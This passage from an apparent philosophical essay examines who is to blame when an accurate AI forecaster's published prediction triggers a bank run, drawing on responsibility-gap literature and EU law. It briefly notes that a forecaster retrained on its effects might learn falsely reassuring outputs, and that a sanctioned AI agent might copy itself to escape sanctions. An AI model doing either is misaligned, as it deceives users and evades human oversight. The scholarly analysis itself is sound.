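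They could hardly plead that the idea was new, since Merton's parable about a bank run dates from 1948. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Social Prediction*, a web page about its research, states that predictions in the social world "always influence what they aim to predict". Its example is a video platform that puts the videos with the longest predicted watch times at the top of the list, where people are more likely to watch them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe machine learning's neglect of such effects, which might have excused a developer twenty years ago but is a poor excuse now.

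Matthias answered, in his footnote about lifts, that statistical knowledge of failures doesn't settle who is responsible for any one of them. Suppose, as before, that about one in ten thousand forecasts starts a needless run, and that the news service covers 4,000 banks every month. That makes 48,000 forecasts a year and nearly five needless runs. If the runs are independent of one another, the chance of a year without any is less than 1%. Not knowing which banks will fail no more excuses the developers than not knowing who will die excuses someone who fires into a crowd. Separating blame for taking the risk from blame for the result, as Matthias does, doesn't help either, because most people would hold the driver with epilepsy responsible for the cyclist's injuries, and not just for setting out.

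### Child soldiers, office workers and start buttons

Sparrow compared autonomous weapons with child soldiers to show how a responsibility gap could arise. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) argue that the example shows the opposite. They accept that such gaps exist. For example, when two ten-year-old boys abducted and killed a toddler, James Bulger, in 1993, no one was fully responsible for the death if the boys' parents couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. But when the children in Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army killed people, Kony and his adult lieutenants were responsible, because they had armed the children and led them to kill.

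This doesn't depend on Kony's aims being evil. Simpson and Müller argue that it is negligent to give even a legitimate task to someone who lacks the technical and moral competence it requires. An adult who gives a learner the car keys and stays at home is to blame if the learner crashes, even if the learner was nearly good enough to drive alone.

The point also applies to the forecaster, which may have more technical competence than anyone at the news service but has no moral competence. Deciding whether to publish a number that could ruin a bank requires both. A service that publishes whatever the forecaster outputs has therefore left that decision to something unfit to make it.

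Robillard, in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, rejects Sparrow's middle region between tools and agents. On Robillard's view, a weapon that is a moral agent bears the blame for its own decisions. Any other weapon makes no decisions of its own, and blame falls on the people involved to the extent that they knew or should have known what harm they were contributing to and could have done otherwise. Robillard thinks it makes no moral difference whether software or an office full of workers carries out a set of decision procedures. This strict division is debatable for weapons, since autonomy seems to come in degrees, but it suits an AI forecaster because almost nobody considers one an agent.

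Sparrow also assumed that an officer has no control over what an autonomous weapon does. Himmelreich (2019) argues that commanders do control whether such weapons inflict harm, and that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command. On that view, the editor's authority to publish or withhold the forecast is already a substantial reason to hold the editor responsible.

Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, argues that a person has control over an automated system through the act of starting it. His example is a car factory that does nothing until someone presses a button. One day a part is missing, and the robots redesign the car to do without it, building something that was in nobody's blueprint. Calderonio admits that it may seem too much to blame the person at the button for whatever goes wrong, but he argues that the robots didn't decide to adapt. They executed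 a program that had provided for adaptation from the beginning. Unlike children, who eventually leave their parents' care, such a system needs a person to start it every time. So a commander who activates a weapon still has control, because they could have chosen not to, and can foresee that the weapon may make errors.

The argument helps the bank less than it seems to. The developers pressed a button to start the training, the news service pressed another to deploy the system, and the editor pressed a third. Calderonio gives special weight to the "last relevant will" that contributed to the harm. Taken strictly, that would excuse the developers and the editor as well, because the depositors made their decisions after the forecast came out. He is also inclined to hold people responsible for effects that appear years later, but concedes that such cases don't fit the usual categories of intent,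 fault and causation. A developer who trained the forecaster a year ago might well raise this point.

Blame also depends on what was foreseeable. Calderonio's commander can expect errors, but the 98% forecast wasn't an error, so the editor would have to have foreseen that a correct forecast might do damage. If nothing would have happened without someone's act, that shows only that the act was a cause. The bank wouldn't have failed if its founders had never opened it, and no one blames them. The editor differs from the founders in having run a risk of a known kind without good reason, so the start button argument depends on the argument about risk.

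### What each of them could have done

Recklessness and negligence can account for all the blame only if each person at fault could reasonably have decided differently.

The developers chose to train the system for accuracy alone and to have it output one number with no explanation. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen say developers of the tools courts use to predict reoffending have a duty to provide conditional predictions, one for each sentence the judge might pass. If the predicted risk is much higher after prison than after probation, the judge can see that prison would contribute to reoffending. The equivalent for the bank would be to show the editor two numbers, a 5% chance of failure if the service publishes a low forecast and 98% if it publishes a high one. An editor who saw both would be very unlikely to think the forecast only described the bank's finances.

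The developers could also have tested the forecaster for influence before releasing it. Accuracy checks would not have revealed the problem. Van Amsterdam et al. (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that medical models can perform well after deployment and still make patients worse off. They want evaluators to measure a model's effects on treatment decisions and patients.

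Khosrowi and van Basshuysen use an invented case to show how accuracy can mislead. By chance, courts have jailed an unusual number of defendants with blue hair. Prison makes people more likely to reoffend, so blue hair comes to predict reoffending, and a tool that relies on it passes its accuracy tests. The connection disappears when a tester compares only people who received the same sentence. A tester of the bank forecaster could similarly compare banks with equally healthy accounts but different published forecasts. If the banks with high forecasts fail far more often, either the forecaster is using information that the accounts don't contain or the forecasts are causing failures, and the developers need to find out which.

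*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* notes that developers who check whether a model's predictions change outcomes usually do so by monitoring the model after release, when it may already have done harm. The paper proposes estimating these effects from existing data before release. There may be little such data for banks, since few services will have published a high forecast of failure for a solvent one. But developers who skip the test are negligent if a careful developer would have run it, and those who find the effect and release the system anyway are reckless.

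The news service had its own choices. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen say that people who use court tools should demand an audit for self-fulfilling effects before using them, and a news service could demand one from its supplier. It could also have required an editor to consider the effects of publishing any alarming number about a bank before doing so.

The editor could then have withheld the forecast. In the bank case this would have been safe, but a service that covers 4,000 banks a month and suddenly leaves one out may frighten that bank's customers. More generally, Ortmann says that once a model is having harmful effects, experts can keep using it, say nothing or replace it, and each choice affects the outcome. Ortmann adds that ignoring such effects is wrongful, just as deceit is, so an editor can't escape blame by choosing not to know what the forecasts do.

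Ortmann shows how publishing the conditional version, which might seem the honest compromise, can go wrong. Suppose an economist correctly says that a bank run will start if 10% of customers withdraw their money. No single customer controls whether that happens, and hearing the forecast repeated makes them all nervous, until withdrawals by 5% are enough to start a run. So conditional forecasts are very useful to an editor deciding whether to publish, but much less safe to print on the front page.

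Depositors had the least room to act differently. Each could have left the money where it was, but anyone who believed the forecast had a very good reason to withdraw it, and it's hard to call that reckless or negligent. Whether their choice reduces the blame of those who informed them is a separate question.

Regulators have duties too, as Khosrowi and colleagues hold. Simpson and Müller, discussing dangerous technology in general, argue that public authorities have a moral duty to test and license it, and share the blame if they don't, because people exposed to a risk often can't judge it for themselves and sometimes never agreed to it. This applies to the bank's customers, some of whom have never heard of the forecaster.

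One objection is that duties like these would make forecasters too expensive to build. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen consider this objection to their proposals for court tools, and reply that they aren't asking for a moratorium. Judges' informal assessments can also be self-fulfilling, and a tool's effects may be much easier to trace than a judge's. The same is probably true of a forecaster compared with a financial columnist.

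With so many people at fault, it may be difficult to say how much of the blame each deserves, but there are still people to blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* illustrates this with the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had given the captain no light to warn that they were open. Several people were responsible, even though no one could say exactly how much each had contributed.

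### When everyone was careful

The no-gap view is strongest when someone was careless. Simpson and Müller also consider cases where no one was. An engineer has to build a bridge to a required degree of reliability, which Simpson and Müller call its tolerance level. If someone drives a seven-ton lorry over a bridge marked for five tons, the driver is responsible for the collapse. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But suppose the bridge is swept away by rain so heavy that it comes once in 300 years. Building a bridge strong enough to survive it would have used money that could do more good elsewhere. In that case nobody is to blame for the deaths, though they are tragic.

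Sometimes a single case can't show whether a product met its standard. If the standard for the malaria drug Mefloquine allows up to one in a thousand people who take it to hallucinate, one patient's hallucinations don't show whether the drug met it, and a regulator has to count cases across everyone who took the drug. The company may still owe that patient compensation, because it sold something it knew could do serious harm, but it isn't to blame if the drug was worth having and met the standard.

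Simpson and Müller call this a "permissible malfunction blameworthiness gap". Everyone did what morality required, so the harm is an accident and nobody is to blame. Despite the name, this isn't a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. Robillard agrees that a genuine accident leaves nobody to blame and sees no problem in that.

A defender of the news service might therefore say that nearly five needless runs a year is the forecaster's rate of hallucinations. Whether that defence works depends on how reliable a forecaster ought to be. Simpson and Müller require autonomous weapons to put civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and at as little risk as technology allows. A forecaster might meet the first requirement, because rumours already start bank runs and a trusted forecast of 5% could stop some of them. The forecaster would then resemble a dam, which could burst but protects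 a valley from more frequent floods.

Who bears the risk also matters, so a lower total wouldn't be enough. Simpson and Müller take an example from the philosopher James Lenman in which 20 million people each face a one-in-500,000 risk of death, which means 40 expected deaths. Halving everyone's risk would reduce that to 20. A second policy would reduce it to 11, by cutting the risk to one in 19 million for 19 million people but raising it to one in 100,000 for the remaining million. The second policy saves more lives, but the million could fairly complain that it endangers them for other people's benefit. Customers of small banks would have the same complaint about a forecaster that calmed the customers of large banks but caused more runs on small ones, even if fewer banks failed overall.

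The forecaster in the bank case is more likely to fail the requirement to keep risk as low as technology allows. If developers can build a system that estimates how readers will react, they can presumably make it flag any forecast that would sharply raise the chance of harm. If they can, a bank run started by an unflagged forecast is more like a failure caused by too much sand in the concrete than one caused by a 300-year flood.

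So suppose, for the hardest case, that the developers did build the flag, tested it thoroughly and had outsiders audit it, and that a regulator approved it. The editor has strict instructions to ask the system about any alarming forecast. One morning the flag fails because of a fault that reasonable testing would not have found. The system gives a reassuring answer to the editor's question, and the editor publishes 98%. The forecaster had predicted the run, but no one could have discovered this in time.

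"Accident" is a convenient word for a faulty flag. According to its abstract on PhilArchive, Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 essay *Accountability in a computerized society* lists bugs and the habit of blaming the computer among four barriers to accountability. A faulty flag is a bug, and most bugs are not as rare as a 300-year flood. The reply works only if the developers tested as much as they should have, and they should have to show that they did.

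### Putting the analyst back

If the human analyst who foresees the run replaced the forecaster in this careful organisation, told the editor that there was nothing to worry about and submitted a forecast of 98%, the editor would be as blameless as before. But nobody would call the result an accident.

Robillard describes a genuine accident as a harm that no rational agent could possibly have foreseen. That doesn't quite fit the version with the forecaster either, because the analyst could foresee this harm and the forecaster had the same calculation. Robillard could instead use his other test and call the harm an accident because none of the people involved knew or should have known. That seems fairer to the editor, but it means that a harm can count as an accident even if the organisation's own equipment predicted it.

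Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, argues that the superiors of Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq, shared the blame for his crimes. Green took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her parents and her six-year-old sister. The army had let him enlist despite a criminal record, and his unit kept him on duty after he told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill people. Schieman argues that officers who send out a weapon that can't tell whom it is allowed to kill would be to blame in much the same way.

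But Schieman also says that Green's blame is more or less independent of his superiors'. If so, replacing Green with a machine would remove his share of the blame without adding to theirs. Schieman answers that people who delegate to sophisticated machines must meet higher standards of foresight and competence than commanders did before. They can therefore be at fault more easily, and in most versions of the bank case they would be. In the hardest version, the bank fails even though they have met those standards.

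One could raise the standard until nobody could meet it. Simpson and Müller call a standard strict when it demands absolute reliability, so that someone is blameworthy for every failure unless they have an excuse. They accept strict standards where failure would be too serious to permit, but not for weapons that make civilians safer overall. A strict standard is a little more appealing for a news service, because nobody forces it to publish forecasts about banks. But the editor in the hardest case seems to have as good an excuse as anyone could, and making the service pay anyway would hold it liable without blaming it.

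The better reply returns to the learner driver and holds that if giving a job to something without moral competence is itself negligent, perhaps the organisation was less careful than it seemed. Replacing the analyst removed someone who could have noticed that a sound bank was about to fail for no reason, and a reassuring message from a machine is a poor substitute. This reply works against a service that kept only a token editor, but not against one whose competent editor asked the right question and received a false answer, just as an adult beside a learner driver can be blameless when the brakes fail. In that narrow case, "accident" seems to be the right verdict, even though the same events would have been a scandal with the analyst in the machine's place.

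The comparison is a stronger objection to the no-gap view in ordinary cases, where someone was careless. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* holds that finding one responsible person is enough to refute the claim that there is a gap. That does refute the claim that nobody is to blame, but the analyst comparison was meant to show that some of the blame is missing. Even if the developer, the regulator and the editor were all careless, none of them knowingly ruined a bank, as the analyst did. Defenders of the no-gap view can reply that once an AI replaces the analyst, nobody has committed that wrong and so no blame for it is missing, but arguments about risk don't establish this.

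The chapter's fallback is that a gap might not matter much. If the aim of blame is to prevent a repetition, a programmer can often do that by repairing the system. If it is to affirm the worth of the victims, there are other ways, such as a funeral for someone killed by a machine. The point about repair is reasonable for a recruitment tool that rejects every woman who applies, because someone will eventually notice. It is weaker for the forecaster, because a true prediction is hard to fault, as King and Mertens observe, and an engineer might see nothing to repair.

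## Proposals to assign the missing share to the machine, an organisation or a volunteer

Replacing the analyst with an AI forecaster may leave part of the blame unassigned. Philosophers have suggested assigning that part to the machine itself, the organisation that runs it, or a person who agrees beforehand to answer for it. Lawyers more often suggest making someone pay compensation without establishing who was at fault.

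### Holding the forecaster to account

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) argue that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. This is a much weaker sense of the term than the usual one. They say that whether a thing is an agent depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to look at. At that level, an agent changes its state in response to its surroundings, can also change state unprompted, and can change the rules that govern those changes. The observer then defines a moral threshold on the same features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any of them violates it.

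The bank case suits this approach because its main features are numbers. The threshold might be that no forecast may add more than ten percentage points to a bank's chance of failing when a harmless self-consistent forecast is available. Publishing 98% adds 93 points, so the forecaster's output is evil in this thin sense, whether or not the forecaster understands what ruin is. It is less clear whether the forecaster counts as an agent, because with fixed weights it can't change its own rules. But an observer who treated the forecaster and software that automatically retrains it every month as one system could say that this system changes its own rules.

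This lets the news service condemn the forecaster's behaviour, and gives it a reason to withdraw the forecaster, without any inquiry into the forecaster's mind. But it doesn't supply the missing blame, because Floridi and Sanders separate morality from responsibility, and responsibility is what went missing with the analyst. There may be nobody to blame for the actions of an agent that is evil in their sense. A reply to them, *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), complains that they left largely unexplored whether an agent that rewrites its own program could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. The designers of a forecaster with fixed weights can't use that excuse, because it doesn't rewrite its own program.

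The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* makes the bolder claim that future machines could deserve blame. It argues that a robot working among people will sometimes do wrong and will need to learn from their criticism. The robot therefore needs what the essay calls "machine guilt", an internal state that represents having acted wrongly and how seriously, and that causes the robot to revise how it judges such actions in future. This state need not involve pain. Blame serves purposes such as marking an act as wrong and getting the wrongdoer to acknowledge it. The essay concludes that if it makes sense to blame a robot for these purposes, the robot deserves blame.

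Sparrow held that only something that can suffer can be punished. The essay replies that people accept the suffering in human punishment for the sake of the punishment's effects, such as deterrence and moral education. On this view, it would be better if disabling a robot to express condemnation had the same effects without the suffering. If people still felt cheated because nothing had been hurt, the essay argues, they should question their desire to see something hurt.

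That is a good reply to Sparrow, but it describes a machine quite unlike the forecaster, which learned to be accurate and has no way of responding to reproach. The developers could try to add one by adjusting the weights whenever a forecast started a needless run, so that similar forecasts became less likely. But they would then be selecting the forecaster for its effects on the world, and it might learn to produce whatever numbers keep banks open, including falsely reassuring ones about banks in trouble.

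The essay also concedes that designers could build a robot to revise its judgements as soon as someone told it that it had done wrong, without any punishment. It says the real objection to autonomous weapons is that armies might deploy ones that are insensitive to moral considerations. In the bank's case, this objection suggests blaming the people who gave the forecaster the analyst's job rather than the forecaster itself.

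### Whether people already blame machines

If blame is a social practice, it may matter whether people are willing to blame AI. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, tested this using forecasts from COMPAS, a program American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will commit further crimes. The researchers took 100 real cases from Broward County, Florida, and turned the program's scores into advice to grant or deny bail.

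They ran two online experiments with about 200 Americans in each. In one, a human judge followed advice from either an AI program or another judge. In the other, either an AI program or a human judge made the decision alone. Each participant read eight cases, four with a human and four with an AI, and learned whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed with statements about the adviser or decision-maker. The statements covered eight meanings of responsibility, including having the task, having the authority, having caused the outcome, deserving blame and owing compensation.

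Participants thought the humans had more responsibility for the task beforehand, rating them at least 0.2 points higher than AI programs on having the task, the authority, the skills and a duty to oversee the work. But the researchers found no significant difference between AI and human advisers, or between AI and human decision-makers, on causing the outcome, deserving blame or owing compensation. Blame and compensation got the lowest ratings. Participants most wanted both human and AI advisers to justify their advice.

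The experiment with advisers is fairly close to the bank case, since the AI only supplied a prediction and a person acted on it, but it doesn't show that people would give an AI forecaster the analyst's share of blame. Neither adviser predicted that its advice would cause harm, so participants never compared a person who foresaw the harm with a machine that had calculated it. The reoffender was also an obvious person to blame, which may be why participants put little blame on the advisers. Failing to find a difference among 200 people also doesn't prove that there is none. The participants were younger and more liberal than Americans in general, and they answered before most people had used a conversational AI system.

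How a machine looks and behaves also seems to affect whether people blame it. The Gradient's essay describes a 2012 experiment in which Robovie, a robot secretly controlled by the experimenters, judged a game. Participants had to find seven objects, and Robovie insisted that they had found five, however many they had actually found. Afterwards, 65% of them held Robovie accountable to some degree, while none held a vending machine accountable. People may well treat a forecast more like the vending machine when it appears as a number on a news site, since it has no face and can't argue with them.

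The legal scholar John Danaher discusses similar findings in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*. People blamed a delivery robot less if it explained what it was doing, and they thought robots less responsible if they looked less human. Neither factor should affect whether a machine deserves blame. Danaher worries that companies could exploit this to avoid blame themselves, by designing machines that attract it. His comic example of misdirected blame is Basil Fawlty, the hotel owner in a British sitcom, who thrashes his broken-down car with a branch.

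### The forecaster as a legal person

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies assign to solve practical problems. They think it's a mistake to ask whether an AI system really is a person, and that societies can assign parts of the bundle separately. For instance, people could sue an AI system even if it had no vote and nobody believed it was conscious.

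Their best precedent is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship, hear a case against it, and sell it to pay the claim if the owners don't turn up to defend it. Judges adopted this rule because a ship that has done enormous damage can be seized in the harbour even when its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, not because they thought ships had minds. Another precedent is the *peculium* of Roman law, a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave to do business with, which limited what the owner could lose. Leibo and colleagues suggest that AI agents could likewise have to hold registered capital or insurance.

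A bank forecaster could have such a fund, and depositors could claim against it after a run. But the case for suing a ship depends on its owner being hard to reach, and the forecaster's owner is a news service with an office and a legal department. Leibo and colleagues are mainly concerned with agents that run for years, control money and may outlast their owners. The forecaster only outputs probabilities and has no use for money, so taking money from its fund would give it no reason to behave differently. Only whoever had to refill the fund would have such a reason, and depositors could sue them directly.

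The proposal does fit one version of the case. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI system that people trust to settle disputes and that keeps doing so after its owner dies. A forecaster could likewise keep running after its company dissolved, with its forecasts still appearing automatically on trading screens and news sites. If it then started a bank run, a registered fund might be the only thing depositors could claim against, and an order cutting off its computing power might be the only way to stop the forecaster. Even that might not work because, as Leibo and colleagues point out, a sanctioned AI agent may be able to copy itself and start again under a new identity.

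They would probably not accept that sanctions leave the moral question open. On their theory, calling something immoral is itself a kind of social sanction, and there is no further fact about who is to blame. Anyone who agrees can close the gap by choosing a useful target for sanctions. But then only a target was missing when the forecaster replaced the analyst, and it becomes hard to explain why the analyst seemed to have done something much worse than the editor.

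### The news service as a single agent

An organisation looks like a better candidate than a machine, because people often blame companies. In *Group Agency*, Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organisations are agents in their own right. They hold that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge its options, and controls which one it takes.

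List and Pettit think "the company decided" is more than shorthand for what its members decided, and their main reason concerns voting. Suppose that a news service publishes a forecast only if it is well founded and publishing it would serve readers, and that three editors vote separately on whether each condition is met.

| | Is it well founded? | Would it serve readers? | Should the service publish? |
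|---|---|---|---|
| First editor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second editor | Yes | No | No |
| Third editor | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The service's own rule requires it to publish, because each question got a yes from most of the editors. Yet two of the three editors think it shouldn't publish. The decision came from the organisation's procedure, and it would be odd to attribute it simply to what the editors wanted.

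Holding the news service itself responsible could supply the missing blame. The forecaster is part of how the service works, much as a research department would be. If its calculation belongs to the service, then the service knew about the run, controlled the number and published it anyway, as the analyst did. Unlike the forecaster, the service includes people who can see that ruining a sound bank is wrong. This proposal also doesn't require finding a single employee who both knew about the run and could have acted.

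Blaming the news service depends on whether it can be said to know what its forecaster calculated. It is also unclear where the organisation ends, because many news services would buy forecasts from another company and receive only the number. The calculation would then take place at the developer's company while the news service controlled publication, so neither organisation would have both. Blaming them jointly would mean treating a supplier and its customer as one agent merely because they had a contract.

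List has applied the same idea to machines. Danaher (2022) reports in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that List argues it may be plausible to treat some AI systems as akin to group agents and give them a form of moral and legal responsibility. However, a forecaster meets List and Pettit's test much less well than a news service does, because it can't judge its options.

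Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, point out that fining a company works only because it hurts people who would have shared in its profits. Some of those people will be blameless, such as a sports reporter who loses a bonus. Danaher observes that corporate penalties seldom satisfy the public. Many people wanted individual bankers punished for the 2008 financial crisis even after the banks were fined. But they could be wrong to want this, and a group agent might deserve the blame even if nobody finds blaming it satisfying.

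### Signing for the forecaster

Champagne and Tonkens propose finding a volunteer instead. They accept Sparrow's claim that neither the programmers nor the machine would be to blame for what a fully autonomous weapon did. But they think a senior person, such as a general or a president, could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapons do. They call this "blank check" responsibility and would make it a condition of holding the office. In return for the office's prestige, the officeholder would take the blame and punishment if something went wrong. To make the exchange fair, the officeholder would also get credit for anything the machines did well.

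They admit that this resembles scapegoating, since the person who takes the blame may have had nothing to do with the act beyond agreeing to answer for it. They think the arrangement is fair if that person's consent is informed and unforced. They compare the person to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for what the officers do as part of the job. They also like the incentives, because someone who will have to answer for the machines has a strong reason to test them first. In their view, nobody should deploy the machines unless someone is willing to take the blame for them.

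The news service could ask its chief editor to sign to accept blame for the forecaster. The editor would then have to take the blame for nearly five needless runs a year, each of which ruins a bank. A sensible editor would refuse or would first demand a flag on dangerous forecasts, and either response would protect the banks. But the service might find someone who would sign for a large enough salary and resign after the first failure, and then hire a replacement. Champagne and Tonkens consider a similar worry about weapons and reply that fewer people would be willing to sign after repeated disasters. That seems right for presidents, who are hard to replace, but less so for someone hired only to take the blame.

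It's doubtful that signing can make anyone blameworthy, though consent can create debts. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to pay if the friend defaults, which is fair, but nobody would think less of the guarantor for what the friend did. Similarly, an editor who signed for the forecaster might owe the depositors an apology, a resignation and a great deal of money without having knowingly ruined a bank. Signing while knowing that the forecaster was dangerous would be reckless, but that is a fault of the editor's own, which is already included in the no-gap view.

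Champagne and Tonkens anticipate this objection. They say it assumes that a person can be responsible for an act only if they caused it or have some other real link to it, and they suggest that automated warfare may be a good place to give up that assumption. Their reason is the rule of war behind Sparrow's ban, but that rule doesn't cover bank failures, and even in war the need to hold someone responsible doesn't make a volunteer responsible.

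The law doesn't give commanders blank-check responsibility for their subordinates' crimes. As Danaher explains in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (2017), drawing on work by the legal scholar Neha Jain, commanders are responsible only if they had effective control, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. The best-known case that seems to go further is the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita's. The Americans executed him in 1946 for crimes his troops had committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he was allegedly unaware of the crimes. Many people think the verdict was unjust, and courts later relaxed the doctrine. Yamashita hadn't signed a blank check, so his punishment was more unfair than the editor's would be. But if he didn't know and couldn't have known about the crimes, signing one wouldn't have made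 him guilty of the killings.

When a person does know that an act will cause harm, the law can assign them all the blame. Danaher gives the example of a woman who mixes poison with sugar and asks her ten-year-old son to put some in his father's tea. The boy is innocent and she is guilty of the whole crime, because she used him to commit it. Someone who had bet against the bank and published the 98% forecast to start the run would be like her. The editor in the bank case, like the boy, doesn't know that the act will cause harm.

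### Paying without blame

Even if nobody can take over the analyst's blame, the depositors who lost money and the employees who lost their jobs still need help, and the law can provide it without finding a wrongdoer.

An ordinary negligence claim usually requires that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the harm, which is hard to show when a machine behaves in a way its makers didn't expect. Danaher describes some ways round this. Under strict liability, a defendant pays whether or not the harm was foreseeable. Under vicarious liability, one party pays for what another did, as employers do for their staff. A social insurance fund can pay victims without charging the loss to a particular defendant. He thinks that tools like these can close most gaps in compensation.

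Under strict liability, a claimant would not have to prove that the news service was at fault, but would still have to prove that the forecast caused the bank's failure, which would not be easy. The service could reply that the bank was weak and that the forecast simply reflected this. The best evidence against this reply would be the forecaster's own estimate of what would happen if the service published a lower number, but the developers may not have kept it. Strict liability could also discourage useful warnings, because a service that expected a lawsuit after every failure it had forecast might stop forecasting failures, including those of insolvent banks.

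European law already covers some harmful forecasts. The EU's data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. In case C-634/21, a bank had refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions and only supplied a probability to lenders. On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant couldn't get a proper explanation from either company, because SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score and the bank wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

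This ruling rejects the defence that a forecaster only states a probability. It would help a loan applicant whose poor score is self-fulfilling, but not the bank, because data protection law protects people, not companies. The law also mainly gives people rights to an explanation and to challenge the decision, and even a full explanation of the 98% forecast would not restore a bank that had already failed.

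The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) comes closer to liability without fault. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim has to show damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. An accurate system can still be unsafe, so accuracy wouldn't be a complete defence if a hospital model's forecast of a patient's death were self-fulfilling. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link where the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

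The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not purely financial losses, and only individuals can claim. So the patient's family might have a claim, but the depositors and the bank would not. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The developers whose flag failed in the hardest version of the bank case wouldn't meet that standard merely by showing that they had tested as carefully as anyone could expect.

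Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the data the system later learns from. The rule is sensible for a blind forecaster that starts a bank run by mistake and then learns from the failure, but it does little about the 98% forecast. That forecaster may have fixed weights, its output isn't biased in the ordinary sense, and the bank fails before anything has returned to the training data. Predicting a bank's failure also isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, although assessing an individual's creditworthiness is.

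### The wish for someone to blame

In his paper on the retribution gap, Danaher argues that compensation wouldn't be enough, because people who suffer harm look for a culprit who deserves punishment. He cites experiments by the psychologists Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley in which people punished offenders according to how blameworthy they were. Some said they cared more about deterrence, but their punishments didn't reflect this. As robots cause more harm, Danaher expects people to keep looking for culprits and often find none. He calls this mismatch a retribution gap.

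Danaher's argument concerns robots that can do many things without human control, and the forecaster does only one. But part of it fits the bank case well. He says that even when the people behind a machine have done something wrong, their fault may be too slight to match the harm. In his view, retribution is appropriate only for intention, recklessness or gross negligence, so an editor who was only a little careless wouldn't deserve it. The depositors would have lost their savings and would have nobody they could justly blame in proportion to the loss.

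A believer in retribution might say that this isn't a gap, since nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. Danaher accepts the point, but thinks the unmet wish to punish has consequences. People may punish someone who doesn't deserve it, or lose respect for a legal system that seems to let the guilty go. There were signs of this after a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. People in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation. Danaher also sees an opportunity for those who oppose retribution, because repeated harms with no culprit might persuade the public to care more about prevention.

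Six years later he went further and argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome. His argument is about tragic choices, in which every option wrongs someone. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it is likely to face guilt and reproach whichever patient they choose. A machine could make the choice without suffering over it. But this relieves people only if they accept that nobody is responsible for the result, since holding the hospital's managers responsible would shift the doctor's burden to them. A social insurance fund could compensate anyone who suffers unexpected harm.

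Companies may call their choices tragic to avoid answering for them. Danaher discusses Facebook, which blamed the complexity of its algorithm when its system let advertisers target antisemites. He argues that institutions should have to show publicly that a choice really is tragic before they delegate it.

The news service couldn't show this about a sound bank, because publishing the equally accurate 5% would have wronged nobody. The claim would be more plausible if the bank were in difficulty. An early warning would then let the first depositors who read it save their money, but the last would lose theirs, while silence would leave all of them exposed to a failure that might not happen. An editor might be glad to leave that choice to a machine, but Danaher would allow this only if the machine weighed the competing moral claims, which a forecaster that learned only to be accurate doesn't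 do.

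## Whether the forecaster's foresight counts as anyone's knowledge

Someone at the news service knowingly ruined the bank only if they knew that the 98% forecast would start a run. The forecaster had calculated that it would, but people may never learn what a machine has calculated. The bank case has four versions, which differ in what people could have learned from the forecaster, and whether the knowledge condition is met depends on the version.

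| Version of the bank case | Who knew about the run? | Who should have known? |
|---|---|---|
| The forecaster outputs a warning with the number, and staff read it | Whoever read the warning | Anyone the readers should have told |
| It would output the warning if asked, but nobody asks | Nobody | Usually the news service, and the editor if the editor knew it could answer |
| It encodes the effect, but nobody can extract it | Nobody | Only people who could have found out some other way |
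| It has no representation of the effect | Nobody | Only people who could have found out some other way |

### When someone reads the warning

Suppose the editor receives the forecast with a note that the bank's chance of failing will be 98% if the service publishes 98%, and 5% if it publishes 5%. An editor who reads this and publishes 98% anyway is in the same position as the analyst, so someone is to blame.

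The note has to contain quite a lot to have this effect. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists four things that a person may need to be aware of to deserve blame: what they are doing, its moral significance, its consequences, and the alternatives. In the entry's example, John presses a button, thinking it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. John seems to have an excuse because he didn't know he was starting a treadmill.

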